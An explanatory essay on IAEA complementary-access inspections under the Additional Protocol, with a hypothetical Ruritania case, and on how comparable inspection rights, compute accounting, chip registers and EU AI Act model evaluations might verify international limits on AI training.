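In one State, officials keep copies of the inspectors' photographs and a duplicate swipe sample. If the IAEA later asks about a machine in a photograph, officials in the capital can look at the same picture. Inspectors also carry voice recorders for interviews, so a careful official would note which conversations the inspectors recorded.

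The IAEA does not allow inspectors to sign the minutes of the meeting. Minutes can include a sentence such as "the inspectors were satisfied with the production records", which the company could later quote against the IAEA. Inspectors can acknowledge that they attended and that they received particular photographs, documents or removed seals. The guide suggests that if a State wants minutes, it should keep them as a note for its own files.

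### The operator's report

One State in the guide requires the operator to write a report after every visit, whether or not officials attended. The report covers:

- when the notice arrived and when access began
- who took part
- where the inspectors went, in order, and what equipment they used and samples they took
- any managed access
- any difficulties, and how people resolved them
- any outstanding requests, including informal ones.

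If no official was present, which could easily happen at Ruritania's shed with two hours' notice, the authority also asks for a copy of the notice and an immediate account by phone or email.

The operator should write the report while people still remember the visit, because the IAEA's account may not arrive for two months. The recorded times are especially useful because Ruritania can check when access began if the IAEA complains that inspectors waited 50 minutes at the gate. But the report is still the operator's version, and a company that caused the delay has a reason to play it down.

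If the company finds an error in its part of the declaration while writing the report, it should tell the authority at once. According to the IAEA's guide, minor errors should not be a serious problem if the State corrects them promptly.

### Why inspectors give no conclusion on the spot

Inspectors in the field have no authority to draw conclusions for the IAEA or to commit it to anything. They also have only part of the evidence. Laboratories need weeks to analyse the swipes, and staff in Vienna still have to compare the photographs and records with satellite images, trade data and the declaration.

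Suppose an inspector tells the company at 17:00 that everything looks fine, and in April an analyst adds up the machine hours and finds 1,200 that the declared tubes and the cylinders do not explain. The company would reply that the IAEA had already cleared it. An early accusation would be worse, because the explanation might just be a missing page from the cylinder log. Article 4.d also requires the IAEA to give the State a chance to explain first.

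The cost falls on honest operators, who may wait months to hear that nothing was wrong.

### What the IAEA must report, and when

Article 10 of the Additional Protocol requires three kinds of statement. The IAEA's general guidance sets them out with the treaty text. The last column is based on an assumed visit by inspectors to the workshop on 24 March.

| Provision | What the IAEA must tell the State | Time limit | For the workshop |
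|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10.a | The activities it carried out | 60 days after the activities | By 23 May |
| Article 10.b | The results of activities on a question or inconsistency it had raised | As soon as possible, and within 30 days of establishing the results | By 9 August, if it establishes the results on 10 July |
| Article 10.c | The conclusions it has drawn from its activities under the protocol | Every year | In the next yearly statement |

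The 30 days begin only when the IAEA has established its results, and Article 10 sets no deadline for establishing them. Ruritania could receive the list of activities on time in May and still not know in December whether the IAEA accepts its production figures. A fixed deadline would help the company, but it could force the IAEA to decide before the laboratories had finished or while Ruritania was still looking for invoices.

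After an ordinary visit to the shed, Ruritania would get the list of activities and the yearly conclusions, but no separate statement of results, because the IAEA had no question to resolve. If the IAEA had raised a question, for example about a new ventilation stack on the shed's roof, the wording of Article 10.b would entitle Ruritania to the results as well.

If inspectors count reactor fuel in the morning and enter the shed in the afternoon, the IAEA reports on the two activities separately because they fall under different agreements. It issues the statement on the fuel inspection under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the model Subsidiary Arrangements also allow 60 days for it.

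The IAEA sends all these statements to the State authority, not directly to operators, and encourages the authority to pass on the relevant parts, including good results. The authority should also assign each follow-up task to a named person and set a date for it, because the IAEA keeps its own list of open points.

The yearly conclusions cover the IAEA's work under the protocol across the whole State, so they need not name the workshop. The IAEA also summarises its safeguards results each year for the Board of Governors, subject to its confidentiality rules.

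### The building with its key in another city

Inspectors sometimes cannot enter a building because nobody there can unlock it. In the best documented case, the key to a building declared only as "space debris observation" was in a distant city.

The operator did not explain that the building belonged to the space ministry until the inspectors named it at lunchtime. Nobody seemed able to open it before the two hours' notice ended.

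The IAEA told the operator that it should have solved this problem earlier. The operator could have obtained a key or asked the IAEA about removing the building from the site declaration, since the building had no functional connection with the nuclear facility.

The State authority called all the ministries involved and got a staff member onto a flight with the key. Meanwhile, an inspector went to the building "to freeze the situation" and phoned headquarters to ask what else the IAEA could do. When the key did not arrive within working hours, the inspectors sealed every way in and finished the visit the next day. The IAEA, the authority and the operator also agreed on how to handle future access.

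The State missed the deadline, and Article 5.a offers no alternative to access on a site. The IAEA still achieved the purpose of the visit, and its guide credits the State's cooperation and efficient coordination. The inspectors' precautions also protected the evidence, because anyone removing equipment risked being seen while the inspector was there and being detected through the seals overnight.

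Sealing only the front door would have been much less useful, because someone could have carried papers or small parts out through a window. The inspectors also had to check the seals before anyone went in, because if one had been broken, finding the room in order would have proved very little.

The precautions still left two gaps. Nobody was watching the building from the time the inspectors named it until one of them arrived. And because the ministry ran the equipment from another city, a seal on the door would not have stopped someone in that city from deleting files. These gaps don't matter much when inspectors want to know whether a building contains a shielded room or enrichment machines, but they would matter if the inspectors had come for computer records.

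The State's behaviour also suggested that it was not trying to keep the building closed. It named the ministry, found the person with the key and paid for a flight on the same day. If it had instead announced that afternoon that the building was no longer part of the site, the IAEA would have had good reason to be suspicious, even though the same change might have been proper a month earlier.

### Telling delay, inability and refusal apart

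A locked door looks the same whatever the reason for it. The IAEA can tell the reasons apart by what the State does next.

| Problem | How it shows | What the State offers meanwhile | What the IAEA should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Access comes late, at a time the State has given | To let inspectors watch or seal the place | A firm time, and a way to stop changes until then |
| Inability | A specific obstacle that the State cannot remove in time and that others can check | Other evidence on the same question | Proof of the obstacle, and access when it is gone |
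| Excessive managed access | Inspectors get in but cannot check what they came to check | A tour without the necessary evidence | Another way to get that evidence |
| Refusal | The State could give access but will not, or sets conditions that the protocol does not contain | Nothing, or evidence on a different question | Access, in writing, with a deadline |

One of these problems can turn into another. Suppose a Ruritanian court refuses officials a warrant for the trading firm's warehouse. Ruritania cannot enter and offers customs records instead, as the protocol's provisions on "other means" require. Three weeks later, an appeal court grants the warrant. If officials bring the inspectors in the next morning, the problem was inability. If they instead postpone the visit for a fire inspection, and then again because the escort is on holiday, Ruritania is refusing access without saying so.

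A missing key proves little by itself. At the space ministry's building, the key came by plane and the inspectors got in the next day. At the Kalaye Electric workshop in 2003, where Iran also said it had no keys, inspectors waited from March to May for full access.

Keeping inspectors out on safety grounds is harder to judge, because radiation or a damaged roof can be a good reason to keep everyone out. The IAEA's guide advises the authority to work out an acceptable alternative with the inspectors. The State and the IAEA can also agree in advance what to do if an accident, severe weather or war prevents the State from meeting its obligations at a facility. If Ruritania closed the shed because of a gas leak, it could let inspectors seal the doors from outside and show them the fire service's readings. The leak would be a weak reason to keep inspectors out if Ruritania's own staff kept going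 in and out.

### From the gate to the Director General

Suppose Ruritania's officials meet the inspectors outside the workshop on 24 March and tell them they may not enter that day or any other. The protocol gives inspectors no power to force their way in. They can ask for the reason, record who gave it and when, and phone IAEA headquarters in Vienna. According to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Article 14 requires the State to permit and protect inspectors' official communications with headquarters, so a guard has no right to stop the call.

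The IAEA would be wise to repeat the request to the government in writing. An official at a gate may have misunderstood his instructions, but a signed letter from the ministry would leave little doubt about the government's position. The second request also gives Ruritania a chance to change its mind before the dispute becomes public.

Ruritania might then offer substitutes, such as the company's order books. It is entitled to rely on other means only if it is unable to give access, and here it has decided not to. The IAEA can still accept the order books, as long as it makes clear that it has not given up its request. They may resolve the question, or they may make it more serious, for example by showing orders for 1,500 tubes.

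If this fails, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The procedure comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement and the IAEA's Statute, since Article 10 of the Additional Protocol covers only what the IAEA tells the State. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board (English text reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, this report goes through the deputy director general for safeguards.

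The Board's options after a refusal depend on whether the IAEA's staff call it "non-compliance". The Director General can instead report that the IAEA has been unable to do its work.

### What the Board can do

| Source | What the Board must first decide | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 18 | An action by the State is essential and urgent for verifying that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons | The Board can call on the State to act without delay |
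| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 | The IAEA is not able to verify that there has been no diversion | The Board may report the State to the UN and take other measures under the Statute |
| Statute, Article XII.C | The State has not complied | The Board must call on the State to put this right at once, and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly |

Paragraph 18 is the quickest tool. Under it, the Board could tell Ruritania to open the workshop immediately, and Ruritania could not delay its answer by starting arbitration over whether the IAEA had a valid question.

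Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if the IAEA cannot verify that Ruritania has not diverted nuclear material, even without proof that it has. Otherwise, a State could protect itself by keeping inspectors away from the proof. Ruritania accepted verification when it signed the agreement, though it might object that it now has to prove its innocence. The Board must consider how much assurance other safeguards measures have provided, so years of clean fuel counts at the reactor would help Ruritania's case. The Board must also give Ruritania every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

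Both paragraphs are about nuclear material, which makes the workshop a harder case than the warehouse. The IAEA's question about the warehouse concerns thirty tonnes of uranium. The workshop handles none, so the Director General would have to explain why missing rotor tubes prevent the IAEA from verifying the State's nuclear material. He or she would argue that 1,800 unexplained tubes could equip a secret enrichment plant, and that the IAEA cannot rule one out until it knows where they are. The argument is reasonable, but Board members friendly to Ruritania could dispute it.

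The word "may" in paragraph 19 gives the Board a choice. The Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but sets no deadline. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the Board did not vote to have the Director General report that decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly until September 2026, about fifteen months later.

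Waiting can be sensible if talks might still secure access. But it also gives more time to a State that is hiding something, so the Board should at least ask for seals or cameras while it waits.

If a State does not correct its non-compliance, the Board can suspend or end the IAEA's help. That could hurt a country whose hospitals depend on the Agency's equipment and training, but it would put little pressure on a rich country.

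### Referral to the Security Council

The Security Council can impose sanctions and make demands that bind every UN member. The Board has no such power, so the most serious step it can take against a State that ignores it is referral to the Council.

Under the Statute, a case can also reach the Security Council without a finding of non-compliance. The Statute requires the Agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, because the Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security. The Board could use this provision if it believed that a refusal threatened peace but could not agree on whether the refusal was non-compliance.

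Referral does not always lead to punishment. In 1992, Romania's new government told the IAEA about something an earlier government should have reported. According to a United Nations document, the Board was satisfied that Romania had corrected the problem and thanked it for coming forward. The Board still reported the non-compliance to the Council and the General Assembly, but only for their information. A State that finds an old violation therefore has good reason to report it before inspectors do.

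When a State resists, political opposition in the Security Council can stop the process. The Board's September 2026 resolution on Iran passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it but could not block it, because no Board member has a veto. Either of them can veto a Security Council resolution, so a State backed by a permanent member may face no new Security Council sanctions even if it loses every Board vote.

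### What the IAEA may infer from a refusal

If Ruritania refuses to open the workshop, the IAEA can conclude that its question remains unanswered and that Ruritania has not given the access it owes, but not that the workshop contains 1,800 undeclared tubes. The IAEA can also look harder at the rest of the programme, for example by checking the company's suppliers or asking to see other places.

A refusal is still evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often a State with something to hide would refuse than an honest one. Say the IAEA thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the company had made undeclared tubes. Suppose also that a State hiding such tubes would refuse a visit 60 per cent of the time, and an honest State 5 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the chance would be:

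0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

If honest States refused 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the workshop held real defence secrets, the result would be only 0.18. These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones well enough to base a finding on them. But they illustrate why the same refusal can justify serious suspicion at one place and very little at another.

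An honest State loses almost nothing by opening a tool shed, so it is hard to find an innocent reason for refusing access to one. It has more to lose at an army base or a factory full of trade secrets. The IAEA should therefore consider what the State would have given up by agreeing, and whether managed access could have prevented that loss. If Ruritania refuses access to a factory despite an offer to cover every machine and send only one inspector, protecting trade secrets is a weak explanation for the refusal.

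The substitutes a State offers for access are also informative. If Ruritania lets inspectors choose any of the company's suppliers and read the invoices, it takes a risk that a guilty State would probably avoid, whereas offering only a letter from the company's director carries no risk.

The IAEA keeps to this distinction in its reports on Iran, which concern the comprehensive safeguards agreement because Iran does not apply the Additional Protocol. Murphy's Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) says that, as of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In its report of 13 November, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion"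 of Iran's declared nuclear material. The Board can act on that finding under paragraph 19, even though the IAEA did not accuse Iran there of diverting anything.

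## Which of these rights would work for inspecting AI

No treaty in force gives international inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre. The White House accord that President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026 is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, participating companies agree to work with an outside auditor, but the accord does not create a single government-appointed auditor for all of them. International AI inspections exist only in researchers' proposals, which often use the IAEA as a model.

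### What AI inspectors would check

Developers train an AI model by having computers process huge amounts of data and keep adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

Several proposals would limit the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict them before training.

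Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which makes the nuclear comparison attractive. The chips are physical, scarce and expensive, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

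*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the options, lists ten ways to detect violations. Three would send inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. At a developer, inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and possibly review code. The paper warns that visits to data centres would probably reveal unauthorised training only if the chips kept some record of their activity.

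*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both that declared computing follows the rules and that there is no undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds supply-chain audits and reviews of computing logs.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals available by July 2026. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors go to a place that another country suspects.

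Visits need little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection of exported chips as established but invasive. It also considers video walkthroughs, in which an auditor tells someone at the data centre where to point the camera.

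### A draft agreement with deadlines

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted articles for a treaty that would stop countries from developing AI far more capable than people. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22.

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster larger than 16 of these must be in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with the type, number and location of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, so a company can't hide a working chip by reporting it as scrap.

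| | Additional Protocol | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the declaration | Yearly | At least every 90 days for the chip register |
| Checks at declared places | Selective visits | Continuous, by inspectors, cameras and measurements |
| Time for the State to explain | No fixed limit | 5 days |
| Trigger at an undeclared place | A question or inconsistency | Credible information about dangerous AI activities |
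| Who approves the visit | The IAEA | An executive council, by consensus |
| Timing | At least 24 hours after notice | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Maximum number | None | 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |

Under the protocol, inspectors must wait at least 24 hours, while under the draft the State has at most 24 hours to comply. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

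The draft's procedure for approving challenge inspections has a serious weakness. The council that approves them would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would let either country block an inspection on its own territory, a power smaller countries would not have. Both would also run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence, but neither could use it to gain access to a site in the other country.

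### A suspected training run in Ruritania

Nobody has tried these rights on a data centre, so any judgement about whether they would work there is an inference from the texts and from how data centres operate.

Suppose Ruritania has joined the draft agreement. A private company there has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents and says it uses the centre only to run existing models for customers. An engineer tells the other countries that the company secretly trained a large new model there over a weekend.

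Under the Additional Protocol, the data centre would probably be treated like the rotor workshop, as a declared commercial place that inspectors may enter only to resolve a question. The engineer's report would raise one. If the engineer had not reported the secret run, inspectors might have had no reason to come, because the building would have looked much the same from outside as on any other weekend.

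The better model for inspecting AI is the right to enter any building on a nuclear site, which inspectors can use even when they have no suspicions. The draft agreement goes further, with continuous verification at declared clusters.

The protocol's ban on "mechanistic" and "systematic" verification would also be a mistake for AI inspections. The ban makes sense for sheds and workshops, which mostly contain no nuclear material. AI chips are more like nuclear material, so inspectors would have to count them and account for their use, much as they account for uranium under the comprehensive safeguards agreement.

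### Why a day's notice is too long

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, working at a realistic but optimistic rate, would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. That is 16 × 730, or about 11,700 chip-days. At the same rate, larger clusters would take:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours |

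Large clusters lose some efficiency, so the real times would be longer. Even so, the Ruritanian company could finish a prohibited run between Saturday morning and Sunday afternoon. If the council asked for an explanation first, the company would have time for four such runs in the five days allowed.

The company would need even less time to remove the result. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. The company could send it abroad over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes and then delete its own copy. Guards searching vehicles at the gate would stop someone from driving away with the chips but would not detect the transfer.

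In a data centre, inspectors would normally have to go in before the State has given its explanation, which the protocol allows only as an exception. Inspectors who are already there could use something like the two-hour notice for nuclear sites, but even two hours would leave far too much time to tamper with a file.

Shorter notice alone would not solve this. The agreement should also let inspectors preserve the evidence as soon as they give notice, for example by requiring the company to stop deleting logs and by recording what leaves through its network connection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. The same agreement could treat deletion after notice the same way, so inspectors would not have to prove what the deleted files contained.

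### What survives deletion

A swipe can pick up uranium years after someone handled it, even if they tried to clean the room. An ordinary AI chip has no comparable residue showing which program it ran last month, so inspectors would have to put together other evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | How much computing the data centre can do | The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work |
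| Electricity records | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Permitted and prohibited work may use similar amounts of power |
| The company's job logs | What the company says it ran | The company can edit or delete them |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Whether declared jobs match the data that went in and out | Someone has to install the recorder beforehand |
| Staff | What happened and who ordered it | They may lie or be afraid to talk |

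Electricity records are useful because the company does not control all the copies. Inspectors could ask the power company for the data centre's meter readings, just as they could compare the rotor workshop's books with its suppliers' invoices. If customers send few questions on Sundays but the data centre used full power all that Sunday, inspectors could ask Ruritania to explain the difference.

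Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors could estimate FLOP from energy use, but perhaps accurately enough to detect only large violations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that a well-resourced State could probably defeat attempts to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption.

They propose "compute accounting" instead. The data centre keeps a register of its jobs, verifiers check that the register is accurate, and the data centre shows that those jobs left the chips too little time for a violation. This is much like comparing the workshop's machine hours with the tubes and cylinders it made.

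A prohibited run, however, needs only 11,700 of the 300,000 chip-days that Ruritania's 10,000 chips provide in a 30-day month, or 3.9 per cent. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's computing, or more than 99.6 per cent if there were 100,000 chips. Even leaving 2 per cent unexplained every month would be too much, since the company could spread a run over several months. An electricity meter with an error of 5 per cent could not rule out a run on its own.

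To check the register, verifiers could rerun parts of declared jobs and see whether they get the same results. Suppose 10 of the company's 500 jobs are false entries that hide training. If verifiers choose 50 jobs at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. With 100 jobs, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that rerunning jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which would be hard to set up.

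Network fingerprints come closest to a lasting trace. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a timestamped hash of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it no longer matches if the data is changed. Verifiers can later ask the company to show that its declared jobs would have produced the recorded traffic. The hashes need not reveal the traffic's contents.

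Unlike uranium particles, this evidence exists only from the day someone installs the recorder. If the Ruritanian data centre had no recorder on the weekend in question, inspectors could not recover the traffic.

Interviews therefore matter more in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's interviews during complementary access as a precedent. Their draft expressly provides for interviews with researchers, and protection and asylum for people who report violations. An AI agreement should do the same, because the engineer's testimony may be the only evidence that the run took place.

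### Finding a cluster nobody declared

Suppose the company instead leaves the declared data centre alone and puts 1,000 chips in the trading firm's warehouse. Those chips could complete a prohibited run in about 12 days.

The right to name any place in the country would be as valuable for inspecting AI as it is for inspecting uranium. But the rule that inspectors must start with environmental sampling would be useless, because samples from the floor or the soil outside would not show what the chips had calculated. Inspectors should instead be able to look around immediately. Within minutes, they could see 125 servers with eight chips each, as well as the power cables and cooling equipment.

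Offering inspectors an adjacent location instead of the building itself would rarely help. The best substitute would be the building's electricity records, which could show whether it used far more power than a warehouse needs, but not whether the power went to AI chips or to cold storage.

Inspectors first have to know which building to name. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The warehouse would use about 1 megawatt. They also report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used mainly public sources to locate the data centres housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch identified the companies that own 15.7 million chips, but inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

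Epoch was looking only for large facilities, so a government with informants and access to sales records could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that finding hidden computing is the first part of verification to become unworkable as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. If 1,000 chips were missing from the register, inspectors would at least know to look for them.

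Tracking chips from the factory does not cover chips sold before the tracking began. Several data centres can also train a model together over a network, so the company might divide its chips among ten warehouses. A right to inspect one named warehouse would then reveal only part of the operation. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year could also help a State that used 60 small buildings, unless the first discoveries led inspectors to the others.

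### Protecting weights and customer data

An inspector who glimpses a rotor may learn something about how the company made it, but one who leaves a data centre with a copy of a model's weights has the whole product, which could fit on a thumb-sized drive. The data centre may also hold the private files of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the inspection.

Managed access suits AI inspections because inspectors mostly need to know how much computing the chips did and whether the chips were training a model. They seldom need to read the weights or the customers' files. Under the draft agreement, officials reviewing training data would be supervised, and a log would record what they opened. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

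Like leaving photographs under seal at the location, that rule prevents specialists elsewhere from examining the evidence. The draft is also less protective than it first appears, because the agreement's technical body can demand copies of the model from approved training runs, including the final version. Companies might object to this more than to any inspector, because a thief could then steal the weights from another place.

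Some checks reveal almost nothing secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves, but their link to the outside is fast enough only for text and too slow for groups to train a model together. Inspectors could check this limit by examining the cables and equipment, without seeing any code.

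However, this would not be enough to enforce the draft's limit, because a group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by itself in about 91 days. The groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would still have to account for how the company used the chips.

The earlier test for excessive limits, whether inspectors would probably find out if the company had lied, works here too. If the company hides customers' names and files but lets inspectors choose which jobs to rerun, they would probably find out. If it lets them count the chips but withholds the logs, power records and network connections, they would learn only that the data centre is as big as the company declared.

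Military data centres would be harder to inspect. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. This is reasonable if the automated equipment is reliable. Otherwise, a government could put a prohibited project in a military data centre for the same reason it might hide a nuclear project on an army base.

### The European power to evaluate models

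The European Union already has a compulsory power to examine AI, although it applies to models rather than places. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the two grounds on which the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model under the EU AI Act. The Office may check whether the model's provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, in particular after a warning from a panel of scientists. In both cases, it must first consult a board of member states' representatives.

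The comparison below uses Article 92 as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| | Complementary access | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | A place | A model |
| Reasons | Written notice gives the reasons and planned activities | The request gives its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines |
| Prior dialogue | The State normally gets a chance to explain if there is a question | The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider but does not have to |
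| Access | Mainly looking, measuring and sampling on site | Through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code |
| Who must comply | The State, which needs domestic powers over the company | The company |
| After a refusal | The Board of Governors and possibly the Security Council | A possible fine |

Dialogue is optional, but the Commission must seek information before it begins a compliance evaluation. The text sets no such condition for evaluations of systemic risks. The protocol draws a similar distinction between visits to resolve a question and visits to a nuclear site, which don't require a question.

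Detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings under the EU AI Act took effect on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what they cover, including the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the protection of confidential information. A provider facing a fine can first see the file and comment on the preliminary findings. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the earlier draft expressly covered access to weights and infrastructure as well as source code. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes the same draft as combining broad powers of access with tightly structured rights of defence.

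Article 92 would be a poor way to find the suspected training run in Ruritania. The Commission must first be able to identify a model and its provider, and the article gives it no right to search a warehouse for chips. If the company kept the model secret and never offered it in the EU, the Commission might have no case.

Article 92 has a clear advantage when officials already know about a model, because they can test what the model does. Counting chips shows only how much computing someone could have used to build it. Officials also don't need to travel or wait to be let into a building.

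But the company might give inspectors a safer version of the model than the one it uses itself. Scher and Thiergart call this a main difficulty in checking another country's models. They suggest using a protected area inside the chip that would run only code both sides have approved and could confirm that the weights being tested are the ones in use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined State. An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the power both to test models and to enter buildings.

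### The case against the nuclear model

One objection is that AI inspectors can't measure physical things as nuclear inspectors do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another. Independent experts could check such a measurement against an objective standard. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and studying models' internal workings has not produced conclusive evidence.

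Belfield replies that the most advanced AI still depends on large, visible and expensive infrastructure. That is a good answer if the agreement limits computing, because inspectors can count chips and read meters, but it does not address the point about harm. Baker and colleagues accept that verifying compliance with a technical rule is a separate task from showing that the rule makes people safer.

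A limit on computing also becomes less useful over time, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks in a way that the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. According to Scher and colleagues, it has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10^22. Sixteen chips, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in 27 days instead of two years.

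One proposed answer is to restrict research into more efficient training and to lower the limits when necessary. This would help, but inspectors would have to monitor research as well as data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including ways to look for secret projects. A few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find than a data centre, and monitoring them would intrude far more on private life.

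Continuous inspection would also need many inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that American regulators already station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Countries would need fewer inspectors if they moved chips into fewer data centres, which the draft allows the technical body to require. But concentrating chips this way would give governments more control over an important technology. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without limits could centralise power and hinder innovation, and they recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

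Trade secrets and espionage may be the hardest problem. The United States and China would each have to admit inspectors who might work for the other's intelligence service. Devices that check chips without revealing their data could reduce the risk. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they warn that States could probably get around these devices until researchers have made substantial progress.

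Martin and Kelly (2026) nevertheless argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and Thiergart suggest using more physical access to make up for immature technology. That could make an early agreement possible, but it conflicts with the usual reply to fears of espionage, which is to rely on devices so that fewer foreign inspectors need to go inside. Until the devices work, each government would have to accept more risk either that inspectors steal its secrets or that the other side is cheating.
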